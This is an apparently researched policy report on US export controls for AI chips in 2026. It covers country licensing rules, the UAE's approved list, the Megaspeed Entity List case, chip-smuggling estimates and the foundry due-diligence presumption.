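The supplier can ship to the American subsidiary once it has confirmed who the parent is and made the usual checks on the site's customers. It then includes the order in its next monthly report. For the Malaysian company, someone has to apply for a license and wait. BIS took more than half a year over Nvidia's H200 licenses for China, according to Nvidia. Those were unusually sensitive, so a hospital group's order might go much faster, but an operator that has borrowed money for a building and signed up customers can't count on that. At $30,000 each, the chips alone cost $24 million, and the operator's lender may want to see the license first.

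Once the servers are running, both companies face the same limits on renting to Chinese customers. If the American company later sells its servers to a Malaysian buyer, that sale is a transfer within Malaysia and needs a license.

Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes a two-tier environment, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A Malaysian bank that wants computing power can rent it from a local or an American cloud company. If the local company is still waiting for its license, the bank will probably choose the American one. The licensing rule therefore hurts Malaysian cloud companies more than it hurts their customers.

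There is a reasonable argument for treating American cloud providers differently from local firms. BIS can investigate and fine an American parent company far more easily than a new firm in Johor with a rented office, and a large cloud provider has much more to lose by reselling its servers to China. But this argument concerns smuggling, and American ownership does little to keep out Chinese tenants, as Oracle's site on Batam showed.

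The rule's effect is harder to predict in a third arrangement, where a Malaysian company might buy servers and lease all of them to Microsoft for five years. National Law Review describes the exclusion as covering an American "ultimate consignee or end user". Under the EAR's definition, an end user receives the goods, which Microsoft would not. But in the same rule, BIS called a Chinese company that rents most of a data center its "primary" remote end user. The Malaysian company could argue that an American tenant is an end user too, and BIS would have to explain why the term has a different meaning elsewhere in the rule.

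### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) negotiated much better terms. In May 2025, the same week the Trump administration gave up the AI Diffusion Rule, it agreed on a framework with the UAE for cooperation on AI. The plans included a very large data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which the local AI company G42 would build. In November 2025 Commerce authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At 54,000 TPP per chip, that is about 1.9 billion TPP for each company, more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed either country over three years under ordinary licenses.

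On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group of close partners. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the military partnership between the two countries and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. It adds that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centers.

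The move to A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips, because BIS exempts countries in that group. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE anyway, with exceptions for recipients on a new approved list. The text, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), requires the ultimate consignee and every end user to be on the list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names the first recipients:

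- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its cloud company Core42; and
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

G42 and Core42 are on the list for only 270 days. To stay on it after April 6, 2027, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for approval. The introduction to the July rule doesn't explain how an Abu Dhabi company could qualify as a U.S. company. Other companies can apply to join the list, and according to Mondaq, BIS will review their requests within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS said it intended to look favorably on license applications involving MGX.

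Approval does not lift the controls on end uses. G42 can import chips freely, but like an operator in Portugal, it needs a license before renting more than 12 million TPP of computing capacity to Chinese companies.

### Whether the November rule changed the UAE's terms

Law firms disagree about the November rule's effect on these arrangements. Holland & Knight lists a "new license requirement" for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved entities. A&O Shearman describes a requirement that carries a presumption of approval and applies only where the July rule already required a license.

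In July, BIS amended the regulations to keep the UAE under the license requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips. It didn't need to make the same change for the more powerful 3A090.a chips, because the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for them was still in the regulations. BIS announced that it would keep enforcing that requirement for the UAE but not for most other countries.

In November BIS deleted the worldwide license requirement. The UAE was no longer in a D group, so BIS had to name it in the new text to keep requiring licenses for H100s and faster chips. The requirement is new in the wording of the regulations, as Holland & Knight says, but sellers to Abu Dhabi already needed licenses. If A&O Shearman is right about the presumption of approval, BIS's promise to MGX gives it less of an advantage than it did in July, since other buyers in the UAE now have similar prospects.

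The table compares the terms for powerful chips in four kinds of destination. It leaves out Chinese companies and others with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, which need a license everywhere.

| Destination | Who can receive chips without a license | Review of other applications |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Any company with US headquarters or a US parent, if the supplier reports monthly | Case by case |
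| UAE | Recipients on the approved list | Presumption of approval |
| Other countries in D:1 or D:4 | No general exclusion | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries, such as Portugal | Any company, unless an end-use or end-user control applies | Depends on the control |

BIS exempts American companies as a class from needing a license in Malaysia, but in the UAE it exempts only particular recipients. Anthropic, for example, was not on the July list, so it would need a license to receive H100 servers in the UAE unless BIS had since added it. It could receive the same servers in Malaysia without one. A Malaysian ministry, however, needs a license for chips that an Emirati ministry can order without one.

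The risk of smuggling alone doesn't easily explain why the US treats Singapore and the UAE differently. Both are trading hubs, and BIS wrote in July that it works with UAE authorities to keep illicit buyers from exploiting the country's logistics network. The UAE also offered military cooperation and investment, which matter to Washington for reasons unrelated to smuggling. BIS can point out that small Emirati cloud companies, the sort of buyer most likely to be a front, still have to apply for a license.

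### Why these five countries

One argument for requiring licenses for the four Southeast Asian countries is that all four had become top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. Garekar reports that Singapore is investigating possible false declarations over server purchases, and that Singapore and the United States are scrutinizing Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers across the region.

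The import figures are weaker evidence of diversion than they look. Many of the chips went to Johor and Batam because Chinese companies were renting them there, and a rented chip that stays in place has not been diverted. Operators also built in Johor for customers with no ties to China. High imports are a fair reason for BIS to watch a country, since many chips could go missing there, but an estimate of how many did go missing would be much more useful. BIS has a separate control on rentals for Chinese tenants, so the country licenses have to be justified mainly as a way to prevent smuggling.

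Brazil fits this explanation least well. It is not among the large importers named with the other four, and BIS's summary of the rule gives the same one-line reason for all five. The Rio Times could not determine how many shipments the requirement would affect (*US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil*, 2026).

One possible reason is a data center that ByteDance's TikTok is planning in the northeastern state of Ceará. In December 2025 the company said it would invest more than 200 billion reais there, about $38 billion at the time. If officials expected Chinese demand to move from Johor, Brazil would be an obvious destination. This is a guess about their motives, and it would again be a reason to control rentals more than a sign of smuggling. BIS has better reason to act early than to wait, because the 2023 rule left Malaysia open for so long, but Brazilian buyers with no Chinese ties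 now face restrictions because of a risk that BIS has not documented.

Chinese buyers can also move to a sixth country. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, and the rule's summary sets no numerical test for adding one, such as a level of imports. BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Import restrictions would go well beyond BIS's usual powers, since ECRA covers exports. For a country like Thailand, a tariff on its electronics could do far more damage than losing some GPUs.

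### First reactions

Nvidia reportedly halted some orders in four countries after the rule came out, and shares in Malaysian data center builders fell. It is unclear how much of this the country licenses caused. Investors learned on the same day that data center operators in Johor would need permission to keep their largest Chinese tenants, which may be the greater threat to builders. Builders can still work for Microsoft, whose chips need no license, but American cloud companies would have to replace a great deal of Chinese demand.

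Malaysia had already begun to tighten its own controls. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could reveal missing chips. A site that has imported 7,000 H100s should need about 10 megawatts when it is busy. If it never draws more than three, most of the chips are either idle or somewhere else, and inspectors could go and count them. If Malaysia enforces this well, its companies should benefit, since BIS considers the quality of a country's controls when it reviews their applications.

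Singapore's ministries for digital development and trade responded within hours that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies. They said that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' export controls. Garekar also reports the Home Affairs Ministry's complaint that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case of the American server maker Super Micro. This matters for licensing because BIS will judge Singapore partly on its cooperation, and Singapore can fairly say that the US was responsible for some of the missing cooperation.

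Brazil's government had made no statement by the time The Rio Times published its article.

The Singaporean ministries also said they were exploring with American officials "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". One way would be an approved list like the UAE's, so that established local operators would not have to apply for a license for each order. The UAE got its list 14 months after it signed its framework with Washington, and in that time it promised matching investments in American data centers.

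## Megaspeed and the enforcement of chip controls

BIS added Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company and Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips, to the Entity List four days after the license requirement for the region took effect. Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China. By late November 2026 prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed, and the company denied breaking any law.

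### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. That would buy about 65,000 B200s at about $70,000 each, the reported price per chip in Aolani's racks. Their combined TPP would be 2.4 billion, three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Malaysia over three years under ordinary licenses.

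A large order did not itself break any rule, because BIS did not yet require licenses for Singapore and Malaysia. Megaspeed would have broken the law by sending servers on to China. But its suppliers could also have needed licenses for servers that never left Johor, if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS gives "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, and 7Road is a Chinese game developer. This raises the possibility of a Chinese parent but doesn't prove it, because a spin-off can have new owners. If a Chinese tenant used more than half of a Megaspeed data center, BIS would now say that those chips had needed a license too, although lawyers dispute this.

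The government has not said which of these it suspects. BIS listed the company because of a "significant risk" that it would divert chips to "unauthorized end uses or end users", which could cover either a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia or a warehouse in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* notes that BIS named neither the products nor the intended recipients. Nobody has publicly established where Megaspeed's chips went, or that any of them reached China.

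### The investigation

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips and opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

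*Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that the New York Times found that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department. This came after Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators, saying that senior Commerce officials agreed to this. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, dates the contact to August 2025 and names the official as Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. It adds that the Justice Department later asked the agents to pause. Commerce says its senior officials never interfered with the investigators' work or told them to share information with Nvidia.

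Prosecutors who take over a case often ask other agencies to hold back, so the pause alone doesn't show that Nvidia influenced anyone. The lawyer's approach, if the Times report is accurate, is harder to explain because the investigators had already turned down a meeting with Nvidia.

Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation. Singapore was pursuing its own case. Two sources cited by RedState say that Singaporean authorities held Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help to trace server shipments, and that Washington did little to help.

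Megaspeed may have kept buying chips after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. A "no sell" list is a private company's policy, so a reseller with stock could still supply Megaspeed lawfully if it knew of no violation. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the H200 licenses, says Megaspeed did keep buying chips. He has also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered the subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The Commerce and Justice departments addressed neither point. The reported $4.6 billion does not show how much arrived after June 2025.

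BIS took another 17 months to list Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Bessent said four agencies had wanted the listing for months. The need for secrecy might have justified waiting at first, because a listing warns its target, but Megaspeed knew about the investigation once agents had interviewed its chief executive. BIS also didn't need to wait for proof, since a significant risk of future involvement in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests is enough for a listing.

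The delay in listing Megaspeed may have had little to do with Nvidia and instead reflected a general reluctance to provoke Beijing during a trade truce. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a sharp break with earlier years. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the government also held off on listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. But BIS was still adding companies in the summer and early autumn of 2025, so the truce does not explain the first months of delay after the inspection.

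### The inquiries in Congress

The case drew wide attention in November 2026, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang. He resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump intervened (Investing News Network, 2026). American officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that officials disagree about the evidence and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion.

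The relationship matters for export controls because BIS can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company, so investigators will want to know what Nvidia's management understood about Megaspeed's customers. Bessent asked Nvidia the same question on television. The two departments accused neither Nvidia nor any Commerce official of wrongdoing, and Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

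Senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees have asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for records by December 1. They want to know whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether Commerce halted the inquiry or handed it over, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that Commerce had delayed restrictions despite repeated national-security warnings. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill to force a decision on listing Megaspeed within 30 days. BIS made the decision first, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and Ricketts responded that Commerce still had to explain why it took so long.

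### What the listing does

Anyone who wants to send Megaspeed an item subject to the EAR now needs a license, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Goods already on the way when the rule took effect had about 30 days to arrive.

Megaspeed had needed a license for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand since November 19, but BIS would have reviewed its applications case by case. The listing makes refusal likely and also covers ordinary goods, such as an American power supply or network switch that anyone else in Singapore could buy freely. Megaspeed can keep running its existing servers, but they will be harder to maintain as parts fail and software needs updating.

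McGuire argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because BIS left out "Footnote 4", a label it attaches to some listed companies to extend its jurisdiction to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a BIS spokesman rejected this reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made.

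The regulations support BIS on this point. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide, so a Taiwanese-made B200 is subject to the EAR with or without the footnote. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* places the remaining gap below the 3A090 thresholds. Chips like the H20 might still reach Megaspeed without a license if they ship directly from Taiwan and contain too little American content to fall under the EAR.

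It is less clear whether the listing stops a company from renting chips, since the Entity List restricts goods and BIS has long treated rented computing as a service. The Malaysian government partly filled this gap. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government would advise every data center operator in the country not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This is only advice, but an operator that ignored it would risk its own chip supply.

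### Why BIS had to name each company

BIS traditionally treats a listed company's subsidiaries as separate legal persons. If it had listed only Megaspeed in Singapore, a seller could have shipped to the Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix under the ordinary rules, provided the parent was not a party to the sale. The shared ownership would have been a red flag but would not by itself have required a license.

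In September 2025, BIS tried to change this by extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, under what is known as the "affiliates rule". For example, a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another would have been restricted. BIS suspended the rule two months later as part of the truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027.

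Megaspeed wholly owns Speedmatrix, so the affiliates rule would have covered Speedmatrix automatically. With the rule suspended, BIS had to identify and name each company. It named Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Megaspeed (Thailand), PT Megaspeed International, MSFusion, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. BIS listed three of these companies under Malaysia, including PT Megaspeed International, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. Malaysia's trade ministry counted only two Malaysian companies.

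The greater weakness is that the owners can set up a new company. If Megaspeed created a subsidiary in Portugal tomorrow, it would not be on the list until BIS discovered it and added it. According to CSIS, smuggling networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer and fewer of them. If BIS lets the suspension end in January, the listing will cover any new majority-owned subsidiary from its first day. It would still not cover a company that the same people own through a relative or a nominee.

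Apex would have needed its own entry under either system because its parent, Alibaba, is not on the Entity List. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue "all legal avenues". A Commerce official said the six companies listed with Megaspeed all had some link to it, but did not explain Apex's link.

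### The Super Micro charges

Prosecutors have made much more specific allegations in another case. In March 2026 they charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders. The California company builds Nvidia's chips into servers. According to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, prosecutors allege a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American technology to China, including AI servers. The hardware in ByteDance's Aolani deal would have cost about as much, but ByteDance would have used those chips over a network, whereas the Super Micro defendants allegedly got servers into China.

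Jensen Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, noting once that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons and doesn't fit in a backpack. But smugglers can ship AI servers openly as freight. Nvidia's critics describe a trade through third countries and intermediary companies, in which the paperwork shows a sale to an apparently legitimate buyer and the servers are sent onward later. Nvidia's defenders respond that the company may not have had verified evidence of smuggling and cannot track every product after the sale.

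The Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried describes an indictment that shows how such a buyer could deceive an inspector. In December 2025 an American officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. Prosecutors say the officer saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which were already in China. The company had allegedly bought at least $510 million worth of Nvidia servers. Although the inspection failed, it gave prosecutors evidence for one of their largest smuggling cases.

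The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, with allegations involving billions of dollars in total. None has been identified as a Megaspeed defendant.

### Inspectors and penalties

BIS has several hundred employees to license and police exports of every kind. Its budget for the 2025 fiscal year was about $191 million, less than Applied Materials agreed to pay in one 2026 settlement. Congress has since increased the bureau's funding.

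Much of the enforcement abroad depends on export control officers, whom BIS stations at embassies to visit buyers and check that goods are where they should be. Only eight worked worldwide in 2025, according to Mint, including one in Singapore who covered all of Southeast Asia. Commerce is adding officers in Malaysia and Thailand. The total should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and could reach 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the President's budget request.

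Officers often arrange their visits directly with the data center, which usually cooperates because a refusal could land it on the Entity List. Local governments generally cooperate too. Scheduling a visit in advance gives the operator time to find its records, but it also lets a dishonest operator set up the room to mislead the officer. Officers can find missing servers by matching serial numbers against the seller's invoices, but they have to check the machines themselves as well as the labels. Even a successful visit only confirms where the chips were that day, which is why some members of Congress want chips that can report their own location.

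The threat of punishment has to make up for the inspections that BIS cannot carry out. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the goods, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The two departments claim an "eighteen-fold increase" in penalties over the Biden administration, without giving dollar figures. The claim can hardly refer to totals, because the disk-drive maker Seagate alone agreed to pay BIS $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that is $5.4 billion. The 2026 settlements with Applied Materials and Bosch total about $288 million. The departments may have meant an average or a particular kind of case.

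Neither of those settlements concerned AI chips. CSIS found that all but one of the seven export enforcement actions in 2026 up to that point involved the Entity List. The year without additions to the list therefore looks more harmful, because a seller can violate a listing only after BIS has made it.

### How many chips are smuggled

The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips account for about 22 percent of China's AI computing power in 2026, or about 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the smuggled chips are worth around $30 billion. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. If the two estimates are comparable, smugglers added roughly 350,000 in 2026.

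Researchers estimate chip smuggling from indirect evidence such as court cases, leaked deals, prices on the unofficial market and sales that known data centers can't account for. The known cases are small compared with the estimates. Super Micro's alleged $2.5 billion would be about 8 percent of $30 billion. Even if every chip that Megaspeed reportedly imported had gone to China, which nobody has shown, the company would account for about 15 percent. Either investigators have found only a minority of the smuggling or the estimates are too high. The estimates may well be too high, given how wide Epoch AI's range was, but the error would have to be very large for smuggling to be unimportant.

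Unofficial prices for H200 servers in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that smugglers were not meeting demand. Better enforcement may have contributed, though demand for computing power also rose steeply over the same period.

The November rule could make smuggling more attractive. Industry officials told the Wall Street Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more lucrative to hide from the US government and send their chips to China. An operator with a hundred H200 servers that cannot get a license by February 17, 2027, could look for American tenants, perhaps at a lower rent, or sell the servers for about $90 million at the October price of about $900,000 each. The new officers in Malaysia and Thailand will start work just as operators make that choice.

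## Chips designed by Chinese companies and made abroad

A Chinese company that can neither import Nvidia's chips nor rent them can design its own and pay a foundry outside China to make them. National Law Review lists this as the third route to computing power that BIS tried to close in November 2026, after renting and diversion. The performance thresholds are hardest to apply to these chips. Anyone can look up the TPP of an H100, but a foundry that takes an order for a new design has to rely on the customer to say how fast the finished chip will be.

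A foundry prints the circuits on silicon to make dies, and often a separate company, the packager, mounts one or more dies in a finished chip, sometimes with memory beside them. The trade term for a packager, also used in BIS's rules, is OSAT, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test". Some foundries also package chips themselves.

### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC stopped making chips for it in 2020, when BIS extended its jurisdiction to foreign-made chips for Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had alerted the Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, but BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

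CSIS, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these dies through intermediaries. Each die can perform up to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 6,400, so 2 million would total 12.8 billion. That is nearly the combined TPP of the H200s and similar chips that BIS approved for China in 2026, although some of the dies will have failed in packaging.

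TSMC should have had some warning, because in 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag. But BIS (2025) acknowledged that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order dies just under the limit and have an outside packager combine them into something much faster. The foundry might never see the result, and its contract might forbid it to analyze the customer's design file. BIS wrote that performance can be hard to judge even with the file.

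### The control on memory

An AI processor needs fast memory as well as logic dies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a Chinese designer that obtained its dies would still have depended on a few foreign suppliers for memory.

On December 2, 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list as 3A090.c. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) required sellers to comply by December 31. The control covers any stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter. A stack of HBM3, the type in the standard H100, carries about 819 gigabytes per second on roughly 120 square millimeters, or about 6.8 per square millimeter. BIS said that every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit.

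The control covers memory sold separately. Once a packager mounts the memory beside a processor, Commerce judges the finished chip by the processor's TPP and performance density, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 after the memory control took effect.

### A presumption against the chip

In January 2025 BIS stopped relying on foundries to spot suspicious designs. Its new rule, often called the foundry due diligence rule, took effect on January 16, and compliance was required from January 31. A foundry or packager now had to presume that any "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" was a 3A090.a chip designed or marketed for data centers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that presuming a chip is designed or marketed for data centers matters because it removes the exclusion for chips that aren't.

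The presumption covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used at those nodes. Node names identify generations of manufacturing technology and no longer describe a physical measurement, but a foundry always knows which generation it is using. Phone processors have used these generations for about a decade. A phone chip that performs 45 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 360, less than a quarter of the lowest 3A090 threshold, but the foundry still had to presume that it was a controlled data-center chip.

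WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip is below the performance thresholds.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packager on BIS's approved list confirms the same.

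For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS planned to raise the limit of 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry calculates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the density of its manufacturing process by the area of the die. If a package contains several dies, it adds up their counts. At 90 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly the density of TSMC's 7-nanometer process, a 200-square-millimeter die has 18 billion transistors. Two of them in one package have 36 billion, which is over the limit. Adding up the dies keeps customers from evading the limit by ordering small dies and combining them later, provided that the packager is honest.

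A dishonest designer could still exploit the limit. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors, a TPP of 4,992 and a performance density of 6.0. A chip with the same design but one third the size would have 18 billion transistors, a TPP of 1,664 and the same density. Its density would put it under 3A090.a, but its transistor count would overcome the presumption. Shipping the chip to China without a license would still be illegal, but the foundry would have little reason to suspect that the chip needed one. A buyer could then link several of these chips together.

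### Approved and authorized designers

Approved designers are companies that BIS has checked and listed. The first list had about 30 names, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other companies can apply, and the committee that decides on additions to the Entity List considers their applications.

Authorized status was meant for companies that BIS hadn't yet checked. A designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, was not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and was not owned by a parent headquartered in one of those places. Group A:1 consists mostly of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate their export lists. The designer also had to give the foundry specified information, which the foundry passed on to BIS. A start-up in Munich, for example, could get its first chip made without waiting for the committee.

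BIS originally intended this easy version of authorized status to end on April 13, 2026. After that date, a designer would also need to have applied for approval, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, which gives companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

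A designer that applies on the last day could remain authorized until June 29, 2027. If BIS has not decided by then, the designer loses its status. The original wording counts the 180 days from the application, so a designer that applied in July 2026 could lose its status before the end of that year. BIS's summary of the extension suggests that applicants instead get 180 days from the deadline, which would give those that applied early more time.

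### What changed in November 2026

The 2025 presumption depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to ship 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, the presumption stayed in force but apparently lost much of its effect. A foundry in Taiwan still had to presume that an unknown designer's chip was 3A090.a, but in practice the presumption alone no longer meant that the foundry needed a license to ship the chip to Germany.

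In November 2026 BIS deleted the worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips and added a narrower one to section 744.23. According to National Law Review, an advanced-node 3A090.a chip now needs a license for any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. Nvidia can still have chips made in Taiwan and sent to Portugal without a license, but a designer with neither status cannot.

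BIS also removed two of the three ways to overcome the presumption for some designers. The change applies to designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or one of the five countries that BIS added to its license list in November.

| Way to overcome the presumption | January 2025 | Designers with ties to listed countries, since November 2026 |
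|---|---|---|
| Attestation by an approved or authorized designer | Available | Available |
| Foundry packages the chip and confirms the transistor count | Available | Removed |
| Approved packager confirms the transistor count | Available | Removed |

Under the location test, if the Shanghai office of a French company designs a chip, it counts as a designer located in a D:5 country and cannot use the two transistor-count routes. Yet the same office can rent any number of H100s abroad under the data-center control.

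BIS said the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use advanced chip production elsewhere. Morrison Foerster counts the foundry provisions among the rule's main changes, although most of the public argument has been about rented chips.

### Two designs at the same foundry

A hypothetical firm in Singapore, owned by a group in Shenzhen, designs a driver-assistance chip. The chip performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 800. TSMC makes it at 7 nanometers on the 200-square-millimeter, 18-billion-transistor die from the earlier calculation.

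Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC presumes that this is a 3A090.a chip. It packages the chip in Taiwan, confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and can then ship it to Shenzhen without a license under 3A090. The firm's Chinese ownership does not affect this step.

Under the November rule, the firm's location and its parent each rule out using the transistor count. The firm can't be authorized, because its parent is headquartered in a D:5 country and Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5. BIS could approve it, but the committee seems very unlikely to endorse a Shenzhen group so soon after the Sophgo affair. TSMC therefore has to keep treating the firm's car chip as a data-center processor and needs a license to ship it, even though the chip has half the TPP of the weakest controlled chip.

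The other firm is in Tel Aviv, has no Chinese owner and sells a chip for network equipment to customers in Germany. The chip also has a TPP of 800, but it has only 25 billion transistors, so TSMC could ship it under the old rule. The presumption would still have applied to a larger version with 45 billion transistors, but after May 2025 shipping that version to Germany would apparently not have needed a license.

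The larger version now needs a license unless BIS has approved the firm. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot be authorized, because Israel is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5, and expects them to "immediately experience disruption" unless they already have approval. The Israeli firm therefore faces much the same problem as the Singaporean one, but has a far better chance of approval.

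The rule is less clear for the smaller Israeli chip. Israel is in group D:4, so according to National Law Review the firm has lost the transistor-count routes too. But Israel is also in A:6, a group of partners, so BIS exempts it from the destination-based license requirement for AI chips. BIS's summary says the change is for designers in places that face that requirement. If so, TSMC could still rely on the transistor count of 25 billion. A cautious foundry would probably hold the shipment until BIS clarified the rule.

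An Emirati designer may now be better off than either, because BIS moved the United Arab Emirates to A:5 in July. Read literally, the definition could allow a chip company in Abu Dhabi with no Chinese parent to be authorized, but not one in Tel Aviv.

### Foundries and packagers

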